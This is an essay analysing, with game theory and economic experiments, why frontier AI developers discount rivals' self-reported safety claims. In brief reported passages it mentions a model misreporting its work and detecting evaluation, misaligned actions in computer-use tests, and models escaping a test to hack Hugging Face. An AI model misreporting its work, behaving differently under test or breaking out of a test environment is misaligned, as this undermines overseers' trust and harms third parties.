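# Why competing AI developers discount rivals' self-reported safety practices

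## What do AI developers say about their safety practices, and why would a rival care?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models that are among the most capable available. Writers on AI policy call them frontier developers. They compete for the same customers, and each publishes accounts of how it tests its models for dangers and what it does when it finds them. Governments and the public are the obvious readers of these accounts, but competitors can also use them to judge how careful they can be without falling behind, given how careful the others are.

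Most of the information about AI developers' safety practices comes from the developers themselves. Much of the testing still happens inside the firms that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a press report from late 2026. In those cases, the same firm trains the model, tests it and writes up the results.

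### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed the idea of such frameworks. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of several areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards even during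 development.

A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A recent example is OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi reviews point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports that the model is the first it has released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its own work. Some of this is unflattering, and thezvi gives OpenAI credit for admitting it.

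Risk reports are newer. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, separately from its model releases. While a system card describes one launch, a risk report covers all the company's public models and some that it uses only internally, rates the overall risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The first, published in February 2026, is over a hundred pages long, with one appendix fully redacted. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, the format also lets Anthropic declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high even as it decides to go ahead.

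A pause commitment is a promise, usually made within a framework, to stop training or releasing a model if the stated safeguards are not ready. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary. In METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. But Google DeepMind's 2024 clause said the company would put further deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it could continue without pausing.

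Developers also make joint pledges. In July 2023, seven companies agreed at the White House to test their systems before release, partly using outside testers, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more have joined since.

Some of this writing is no longer voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

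### Four kinds of claim

Sorting by document does not help a rival much, because a single document can contain statements of very different standing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra is a case in point. OpenAI states there that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Within a few lines it adds that it has isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. The first statement is about a product that customers can use, whereas the second is about rooms and servers that no customer will ever see. It is more useful to sort claims by what they are about:

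1. **A released model's behaviour.** The model refuses a certain kind of request, say, or misreports its own work at a certain rate.
2. **Internal practice.** This takes in training, security and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a good many claims of this sort, for instance that the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research.
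3. **Policy.** These claims concern the rules now in force and who applies them. Anthropic's policy gives the final decision on a risk report to its chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and adds the board and an oversight trust in some cases.
4. **Future conduct.** A pause commitment belongs here, as does any statement of what the company will do once a model crosses a threshold.

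A rival can check claims about a released model far more easily than other safety claims. It can buy access, put the same questions to the model and compare the answers with the system card. These tests have limits, however. Anthropic has warned, according to Business Standard, that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was under test, and a competitor's testers would face the same difficulty.

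A rival can check almost nothing about internal practice. Anthropic commits to showing its complete, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its employees, but this gives competitors no access. Policy is easier to check because the text is public. A rival can confirm that Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and can see in the change log what changed. But it can't see how much the policy affects decisions in a meeting where a launch date is at stake. A rival can't check a commitment about future conduct until the condition it depends on arises, and by then the rival has already had to make its own decisions.

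### Why a competitor would care

Safety work is expensive. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper that much of the later discussion draws on, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, list the money spent on data, testing and research, the performance lost when a company limits a product, and the revenue lost on products it decides not to build. The largest burden may be delay. If the first company to market wins customers, data and talent that later arrivals cannot easily win back, every month of extra testing puts a company at a disadvantage. Monitoring also uses compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in compute. A rival that does without such monitoring can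 use that power for other work.

This starts what Askell and colleagues call a race to the bottom. One company cuts back its safety work to move faster. The others now expect to finish lower in the race, so they have a reason to cut back too. If all of them do, they end up in roughly the same order as before but with riskier products, and each is worse off than if they had all kept up their safety work. Drug companies also race to market, but without a general collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for their failures much more than they penalize AI companies.

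The argument depends on coming first being worth a lot, which its proponents admit may be false. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this advantage is often larger than the advantage of moving first. If that holds for AI, developers are under less pressure to cut corners.

Suppose it is strong, though, and take two developers. Each can be careful or careless, and neither knows what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the first developer assigns to its rival's being careful. Write *a* for its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. Being careful is then the better choice when

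*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Askell and colleagues derive from this inequality five factors that make cooperation more likely. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing in everything else. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper.

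| Factor | Change in the inequality | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose what they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Fraud and compliance staff from different firms meet to share methods, and all of them manage risk better |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Electronics makers must use lead-free solder to sell in the EU, so one that ignores the rule does the others little harm |
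| Low advantage | *c* falls | A maker that departs from the USB standard ends up with a plug that fits few devices |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | The Three Mile Island accident hurt the whole US nuclear industry, which then set up and paid for its own inspectorate |

Safety documents can affect trust more directly than they can affect the other four factors, but whether trust matters depends on those four. If *c* is greater than *a* and *d* is greater than *b*, a developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round of it, no evidence of a rival's caution should change a self-interested developer's decision. If instead *a* is greater than *c*, while *d* is still greater than *b*, each developer would rather be careful as long as the other is, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The developer should then be careful whenever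 *p* exceeds (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)), and a believable report from the rival could raise *p* above that threshold. Repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, because a company that cuts corners risks later retaliation. Askell and colleagues leave open how bad the problem will be in AI.

They also acknowledge that their model simplifies by assuming each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. In practice, it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement at all. The inequality includes only the developer's belief about its rival, and the developer must base that belief on something.

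At least one developer's rules depend on what it believes about its rivals' safety. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic commits to act if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their standard, and delay its own work until it can. This commitment replaced an earlier one that did not depend on rivals. Anthropic concedes in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds.

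### What it means to discount a claim

A developer discounts a rival's safety claim when it changes its estimate of the rival's caution by less than the claim would justify if taken at face value. Suppose a developer thinks there is a five in ten chance that a rival tests its models thoroughly. The rival then publishes a detailed framework that would raise the chance to nine in ten if it were entirely true and complete. If the developer raises its estimate only to six in ten, it has discounted the framework but still learned something from it. If it stayed at five in ten, it would be treating the framework as worthless.

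A developer could reasonably discount a rival's risk report even if it believed the rival was honest. The rival may be mistaken. Askell and colleagues note that neural networks are hard to interpret, so a developer may be overconfident about its own system or underinvest in safety without meaning to. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A report can also be accurate but incomplete, since companies redact material for security and commercial reasons. A company that means to follow its policy today may also change it later, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision.

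Executives may hardly read competitors' safety reports and instead watch their products, prices and release dates. Direct evidence either way is scarce, but one public statement fits this view fairly well. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a statement that drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nothing a rival writes about itself would trigger that adjustment without a release. Still, OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival's safeguards were "comparable". Some safeguards would be visible in the product, but for others, such as the security around the model or the monitoring of its use inside the company, OpenAI would have little to go on except the rival's own account.

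## When can a claim that costs nothing be believed?

A developer can announce that it closely monitors its models inside the company, or that it will hold back a launch if the safeguards are late, for little more than the staff time needed to write it. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk if competitors can't check it and no law or contract holds the company to it, though it may still affect what listeners believe (Farrell and Rabin, *Cheap Talk*, 1996). Some safety claims aren't cheap talk, because competitors can test them on a released model or because California's Senate Bill 53 makes a large developer's framework binding. But most claims about internal practice come close to it, as do many promises about future conduct.

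Farrell and Rabin think a claim can be informative even when lying carries no direct penalty. Talk doesn't directly change anyone's payoff, but people act on what they hear, and their actions affect the speaker. If a lie would lead the listener into a mistake that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

### Information shrinks as interests diverge

Farrell and Rabin's example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability when the firm does not. The firm has a demanding job, which it wants to fill with someone able, and an undemanding one, which an able person would do badly out of boredom. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she will tell the truth, and the firm can believe her. If instead the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. Farrell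 and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. Sally's claim is self-signalling only when she prefers the job that suits her.

In most real cases, the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. The standard model of these cases comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker knows some quantity that the listener does not, and would like the listener's estimate to be a little too high. The speaker's message can then at best place the truth within a range. Crawford and Sobel also show that, in one sense, messages carry more information the more similar the two parties' preferences are.

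Suppose a developer runs a share *t* of the recommended safety tests, where *t* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A rival wants to estimate *t* as accurately as possible, but the developer wants the rival's estimate to be *t* + *b*.

- If *b* is 0.05, the speaker can credibly distinguish at most three ranges: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1.
- If *b* is 0.1, only two are left, below 0.3 and above it. A developer at 0.25 would like the listener to believe 0.35. Admitting to the low range gives an estimate of 0.15, and claiming the high range gives 0.65, which is further off, so it tells the truth.
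- If *b* is 0.25 or more, the message carries no information at all.

The ranges are narrower at the bottom, so a modest claim is more informative than a proud one.

In the model, a listener also can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount. As Farrell and Rabin point out, a speaker who expects the subtraction will add the same amount to the claim beforehand. A vague claim can still be believed because the next stronger claim would be too great an exaggeration to be worth making. This works only if the speaker doesn't want the listener to overrate it by too much. A developer might not want its rivals to overrate its caution if it feared that they would then rush ahead. Otherwise it would always prefer to look more careful.

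### Two developers, with numbers

The payoffs in this example are invented. Two developers each choose to be careful or careless, where careless means skipping safety work to go faster. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the game is the same for the other.

| | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer careless | 3 | 2 |

Each developer would rather be careful if the other is, so this is a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the earlier inequality becomes 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a developer should be careful only if it believes the probability *p* that its rival is careful is above 2/3.

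Now suppose that the rival speaks first. Some developers are careful by disposition and others careless, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. A careless rival gets 2 if the listener is careless and 3 if the listener is careful, so it gains 1 by passing as careful. A careful rival gains 4 by being believed. Both types therefore say "we are careful". By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer making this claim is in fact careful is

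(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

The claim leaves the listener's estimate unchanged at 1/2, which is below 2/3, so the listener chooses to be careless. It can do so without believing that its rival is lying. Half of the developers that make the claim are telling the truth, but the listener cannot tell which ones because the others say the same thing. A lecture on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general rule that if the speaker wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is, no equilibrium of the game conveys any information.

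The calculation assumes that every careless developer makes the claim. If only a share *s* of them did, the probability that a developer making the claim is careful would rise to 1/(1 + *s*), which reaches 2/3 when *s* is 1/2. So the claim would persuade the listener if at least half of the careless developers kept quiet, out of honesty or fear of a penalty for lying. A listener that started above 2/3 would have been careful without hearing the claim.

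### Aumann's argument about promises

The example treats carelessness as a fixed disposition, but a developer may be undecided and waiting to see what it can expect of others. Two undecided developers could agree to be careful, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann used a game with the same structure to argue that such an agreement still cannot be relied on to hold without enforcement. A player who distrusts the other, and has privately decided to play safe by not cooperating, would still like the other to cooperate and so would also agree. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

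Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "We will be careful" passes this test, since a developer that expects to be believed gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. It fails the second test, self-signalling, because a developer that means to be careless would also want its rival to believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma the promise fails both tests, so talk should achieve nothing.

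They apply the same distinction to two rival firms, one of which proposes that both restrict output until one of them cheats. Each firm does best by keeping to the plan if the other does. But a firm that intended to cheat would also make the proposal, to earn high profits for one period while its rival restricted output. The proposal would distinguish honest firms from dishonest ones only if a firm caught cheating ended up worse off than if the two had never cooperated. The same condition would apply to an agreement between AI developers to slow down.

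Even so, Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would do a good deal to help stag hunters cooperate. The disagreement depends partly on when the speaker decides what to do. A speaker that has already decided may have reason to misreport its choice. If it is still deciding and expects the listener to believe it, doing what it said is also its best option.

### How talk can stop an arms race

The most developed argument that such claims can be believed concerns states deciding whether to build new weapons. In the model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), almost every government would prefer that neither side build them, but would build if it expected the other to. Each government knows its own cost of arming but not the other's, and a few have costs so low that they will arm whatever the other does.

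Those few can make everyone worse off. Suppose the developers in the earlier example expect different amounts of harm, *k*, from their own carelessness, such as through accidents or lost customers. A careless developer gets 5 − *k* if its rival is careful and 4 − *k* if its rival is careless, so *k* = 2 reproduces the table. Let *k* be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3.

1. Developers with *k* below 1 do better by being careless whatever their rival does. They make up a third of the total.
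2. Everyone else must now allow for at least a 1/3 chance of a careless rival. At that chance, developers with *k* below 2 prefer to be careless too.
3. The chance of a careless rival is now 2/3, and this is enough to tip everyone with *k* below 3.

All the developers end up careless, although two thirds would have been careful if they had been sure their rival would be too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the group that starts this process can be arbitrarily small. Let *L* be the loss from being the only one not to arm, and *F*(*k*) the share of players whose cost of arming is *k* or less. If *F*(*k*) × *L* is at least *k* for every possible *k*, an arms race is certain. They call this the multiplier condition, and it fails only if low-cost players are too rare for arming to spread.

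Baliga and Sjöström then let each side send a free message, "dove" or "hawk", before it decides. They find an arrangement that works, in which governments fall into three groups by toughness and only the middle group says "hawk". The more obvious arrangement, in which tough governments say "hawk" and peaceful ones say "dove", fails because the toughest governments would rather be taken for doves.

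| | Meets a very tough type ("dove") | Meets a fairly tough type ("hawk") | Meets a normal type ("dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough** ("dove") | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough side arms |
| **Fairly tough** ("hawk") | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| **Normal** ("dove") | Only the very tough side arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

A fairly tough government wants above all to do whatever the other side does. Saying "hawk" provokes more opponents into arming, but it removes any doubt about what they will do. Two hawks can leave each other alone, because each can tell from the message that the other is not a very tough government, the kind that always arms. Very tough governments say "dove" so that they can arm against an unprepared opponent, while normal governments say "dove" and mean it. Because the fairly tough governments have said "hawk", so few of the remaining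 doves are dangerous that a normal government can risk trusting them. If very tough governments are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that normal governments sometimes fall victim to very tough ones, and that no arrangement based on cheap talk can both avoid this and prevent an arms race that would otherwise be certain. There is always another equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages. Talk is useless if arming alone is attractive enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma. As a historical example of a tough government posing as a peaceful one, they cite the 1935 accord in which Britain limited the German fleet to 35% of its own, which Hitler had no intention of respecting.

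Among AI developers, the one-third share of incorrigibles in the example above would probably be too high for this to work. The arrangement also depends on some players choosing to say "hawk", but developers overwhelmingly say "dove" in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 warning that it might adjust its own requirements in response to a rival's release may be the closest to a "hawk" message. If nearly everyone says "dove", the message filters nobody out, and the listener keeps its starting estimate.

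Unwelcome statements may be more informative than reassuring ones. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can build arms, change its alliances or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. An adversary's cheap talk can then change beliefs about its intentions, partly because a threat may provoke these responses, so a state has a reason not to make threats it doesn't mean. An admission in a system card works in a similar way. OpenAI has little apparent reason to invent its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra leaves out known obstacles more often than its predecessor did. But the admission concerns a flaw in a product, so a competitor can believe it and remain unsure how carefully OpenAI secures its internal systems.

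### What happens when people play these games

Economists have tested these arguments with students playing for money. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared play without messages, with messages from one player, and with messages from both. In one game, a safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did, while a risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players made the risky choice 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. However, the game doesn't test Aumann's argument, because a player who chose the safe option had nothing to gain by misleading the other.

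Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, changed the payoffs so that a player could gain by misleading the other. The safe choice now paid 900 if the other player took the risk of cooperating and 700 if not. With two-way messages, players announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time. They made it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both players had announced it, they followed through only half the time. Clark and colleagues read this as support for Aumann, though messages did increase cooperation somewhat.

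*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) is the closest test of the developers' problem. Charness had 252 students in Barcelona play ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In most sessions, one player in each pair sent a written note with their intended move. One of the games has the payoffs of the example above on a different scale (90, 80, 70 and 50 in place of 4, 3, 2 and 0), so its threshold is also 2/3. In that game, both players cooperated 84% of the time with a note and 21% without. Results with notes were much the same in two riskier versions, with thresholds of up to 7/8. Charness also tried having the sender choose a move before writing the note, and he ran a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

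| Condition | Senders who announced cooperation | Announcers who then cooperated or already had | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | – | – | 16% |
| Note, then choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Choice, then note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann's logic did not predict behaviour when players sent their messages before choosing. Almost everyone promised to cooperate, almost everyone who promised kept their word, and partners were right to believe them. When players chose first, 43% of the cooperative claims were false. Of the six groups that played this way, two cooperated almost throughout, two quickly stopped, and two remained mixed. Using his most cautious statistical test, Charness could not distinguish these results from play without messages.

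In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 senders promised to cooperate and seven did, so the students were not simply honest people who felt bound by what they had written.

It is unclear why Clark and colleagues got weaker results. Charness used their payoffs with one-way notes and saw 84% cooperation, so two-way messages, computer messages or a different group of students may explain the difference. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, work out what inexperienced players should do in such games and find that two-way talk raises payoffs in some and lowers them in others.

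### From students to AI developers

Whether these results apply to AI developers depends first on which game the developers are in. The students could read their payoffs off a sheet of paper, and their cooperation rate was 86% or 2% depending on those payoffs. The race between AI developers could be closer to a stag hunt or to a prisoner's dilemma, and this may change with the value of being first. A developer also has to guess its rival's payoffs.

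It also matters whether a claim comes before or after the action it describes. A system card describes testing that the company has already done or not done. This resembles Charness's condition in which the choice came first, where claims were much less reliable. A pause commitment looks more like the promising condition, because the company speaks before it acts. But the students made their moves minutes after writing their notes, whereas a developer may have to honour its promise years later, under different competitive pressure and possibly a revised framework.

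The stakes in Charness's experiment were also much lower than those AI developers face. The students earned about $10 each on average, and a player whose partner lied lost well under a dollar. It is mildly encouraging that riskier payoffs barely changed their behaviour, but even then they had little money at risk. A developer that delays a flagship model because it trusted a rival's promise could permanently lose customers and staff, so it would presumably want more than a message from the rival.

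A handful of AI companies face one another with every release, whereas Charness's players met strangers in each round, so the companies should find it easier to cooperate. Charness remarks that reputation can make coordination easier outside the laboratory, and the rival firms in Farrell and Rabin's example sustain cooperation by threatening to end it. Both mechanisms work only if someone notices the cheating. Charness's players could tell, because their payoffs at the end of each round revealed what their partners had done. Developers cannot see their rivals' tests, internal monitoring or security. If a company neglects them and nothing goes visibly wrong, its competitors may never find out, and its reputation can stay intact.

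*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot signal good intentions by itself. A phrase acquires its meaning from how consistently the companies that use it behave in a certain way, and listeners need some feedback to learn whether they do. If careful and careless companies alike describe their work as "rigorous testing", the phrase stops distinguishing between them, even if they all use it in good faith, and a careful company cannot restore its meaning alone.

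More rivals make the problem harder. If a developer faces four rivals, and a single careless one leaves it with the payoff of 0, the 2/3 threshold applies to the chance that all four are careful. If their choices are independent, the developer must think each one about 90% likely to be careful. Charness cites earlier experiments in which small fixed groups settled on the best outcome for everyone while large groups failed to.

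Rosenstock notes that the same public statement can mean different things to customers, regulators, employees and competitors. The careless developer in the example gained 1 from being believed, all of it from its rival's response. Any business, goodwill or lighter regulation that the statement brings from other readers adds to the reward for publishing it.

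## What does a developer gain by appearing more careful than it is?

Customers, job candidates, investors, legislators and journalists read a developer's safety claims, as its rivals do, and each group can give the developer something it wants. Whether they reward careful work or only the appearance of it depends mostly on what they can find out.

A little algebra makes this more precise. Let *r* be the value of what an audience gives a developer it believes to be careful, and *m* the cost of the safety work. A developer that skips the work but claims to have done it saves *m*. With probability *q* the audience finds out and withdraws the reward. A developer that does the work ends up with *r* − *m* and a pretender with (1 − *q*)*r*, so the work pays for itself only when

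*qr* > *m*

If appearing careful earns a developer 100 and the safety work costs 20, the audience would have to expose more than one pretender in five to make doing the work more profitable than pretending. If it exposes none, pretending is more profitable however large the reward is. The calculation leaves out conscience, legal penalties and the harm that careless work might do to the company, all of which favour doing the work.

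### Customers, recruits, investors, journalists and rivals

A company that lets an AI agent operate its computers will notice if the agent ignores instructions, so it has a reason to pay more for one that follows them. OpenAI appealed to such customers when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a Tom's Hardware news analysis from November 2026, reports that in one internal test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model did something it was not supposed to do, fell to 3.4% from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers will have a fair idea within months whether the improvement is real.

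Customers have much less reason to care how a developer guards its unreleased models, and some safeguards make the product worse for them. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, complains that Anthropic covertly throttled AI researchers' work with its Fable 5 model and continued openly once they found out. A customer in that position might prefer a developer that talked about safety and restricted less.

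Recruits may have more influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. After a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei calls the general effect a "Race to the Top" and adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

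This is the most concrete account available of a developer gaining from a reputation for caution, but it comes from Amodei, who benefits from that reputation. He doesn't name a practice or a company that copied one, and a company that becomes "interested" in a practice could adopt it or just advertise it. thezvi also argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite a safety practice, so other companies may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about safety.

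Still, recruits, unlike other audiences, soon see the company from the inside, and if they don't like what they find, they can leave and say why. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after at most four months, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives", and his post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). A developer that recruits on a false reputation for safety hires people who are likely to notice and object.

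Appearing careful can help a developer attract investors, who decide early and with limited information. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public. In the same weeks, Daily Sabah reported, both warned about AI systems that could design their own successors and suggested that the whole industry slow down together. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, said the talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash against AI. That backlash matters to shareholders, and Townhall, citing CNBC, expected Anthropic's filing to list it as a risk. Warnings can also impress investors by implying that the product is extremely powerful, and a company can get either benefit without doing any safety work.

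The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much, because OpenAI has called for an international AI authority since 2023. Investors are a tempting audience because they pay at the offering, long before they could learn how well the company tests its models. Staff and founders who keep their shares would suffer from a later scandal, and the company could face lawsuits over misleading statements. Without these risks, *q* would be close to zero when it matters.

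Journalists can report a promise on the day a company makes it, but it may take months to learn whether the company has kept it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched him within a day. Both commitments made news around the world. By November, thezvi had concluded that evaluators were getting in but without the full access promised, a finding that mainly interested specialists. Candour can also bring bad coverage. The risk reports that thezvi praises often contain findings that embarrass the company, and a company that runs fewer tests has fewer such findings to publish.

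A developer that appears careful might gain ground because its rivals slow down in response. It could gain much more than in the earlier stag hunt example if developers agreed to a joint pause like the one Anthropic proposed in June 2026, on condition that no competitor used it to get ahead. A company that secretly kept training would then gain a lead while the others paused. Rivals know what safety work costs and what its results normally look like, and researchers who change employers presumably bring some knowledge of their old company. But a rival has little more evidence about internal practice than a journalist does, and it stands to lose more by being wrong.

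### Legislators and two opposite suspicions

Developers lobby legislators for fewer rules or for rules they prefer. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic almost tripled its own, to $3.53 million, according to *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Some critics think the companies talk about safety to persuade legislators that the industry can police itself. Others think the companies want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors more. That would be a form of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain control of the regulation.

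People who suspect that developers try to appear careful in order to prevent regulation can point to some of their executives' political donations. While OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules, its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes regulation that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, and Brockman has written that being in favour of AI does not mean being against regulation. The couple reportedly backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Leading the Future says it supports a strong national framework.

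*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for governments to create testing and auditing regimes with the company's lobbying against such requirements proposed in California, and OpenAI's stated support for regulation with its lobbying to weaken European rules. ControlAI doesn't include the companies' explanations, and a company can support regulation in general while honestly thinking a particular bill is bad. OpenAI's reversal on California's Senate Bill 53 is harder to explain as a change of view about policy design. OpenAI opposed the bill, then asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI may have learned something from the incident, or it may have needed to look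 responsible.

Both officials and investors have raised the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing the companies of wanting to form a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said AI companies were asking for barriers to entry, which "sure sounds like moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Even Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules the company favours could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

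The argument that safety rules favour large developers depends on fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. Rules could also hurt developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and many are cheaper. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a July 2026 letter supporting a permissive policy towards open-weight models. Anthropic declined to sign, citing public safety, and Amodei has said that he does not want to ban open-weight models as a category.

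The fixed-cost argument is weaker when a law exempts small companies, as Senate Bill 53 does from its framework requirement. A large developer of open models, such as Meta, would not be exempt.

Some kinds of evidence would help to tell these motives apart:

| Evidence | A developer that wants no rules | A developer that wants rules to burden competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law overriding state laws | Favours it even if Congress puts nothing in their place | Favours it if it comes with the federal rules it wants |
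| Liability for harm | Opposes it | Prefers audits, whose cost weighs less on a large company |
| Exemptions or public funding for small developers | Has little interest in them | Opposes them |
| Adopting a rule before it is law | Does so to show that no law is needed | Waits until the rule binds its competitors |

Anthropic's public positions don't fit either column well. Townhall complained that Amodei had not mentioned liability in September. In November he wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability for harm, that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a group that opposes overriding state laws, and it began working with embedded evaluators before any law required it. OpenAI's record is more mixed. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure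 that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September the company backed mandatory independent audits in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, without endorsing the whole bill.

Public positions are easy to take, however. The amendments that a company's lobbyists request in private would be better evidence, particularly those that change who pays without changing how safe the models are. Suppose a bill could either make small developers pay for their own audits or have the government pay. A company concerned only with safety should accept either version, while one that wants to burden competitors would fight for the first. A developer's insistence that a rule cover everyone would be weaker evidence, because a sincere developer would also worry about careless rivals.

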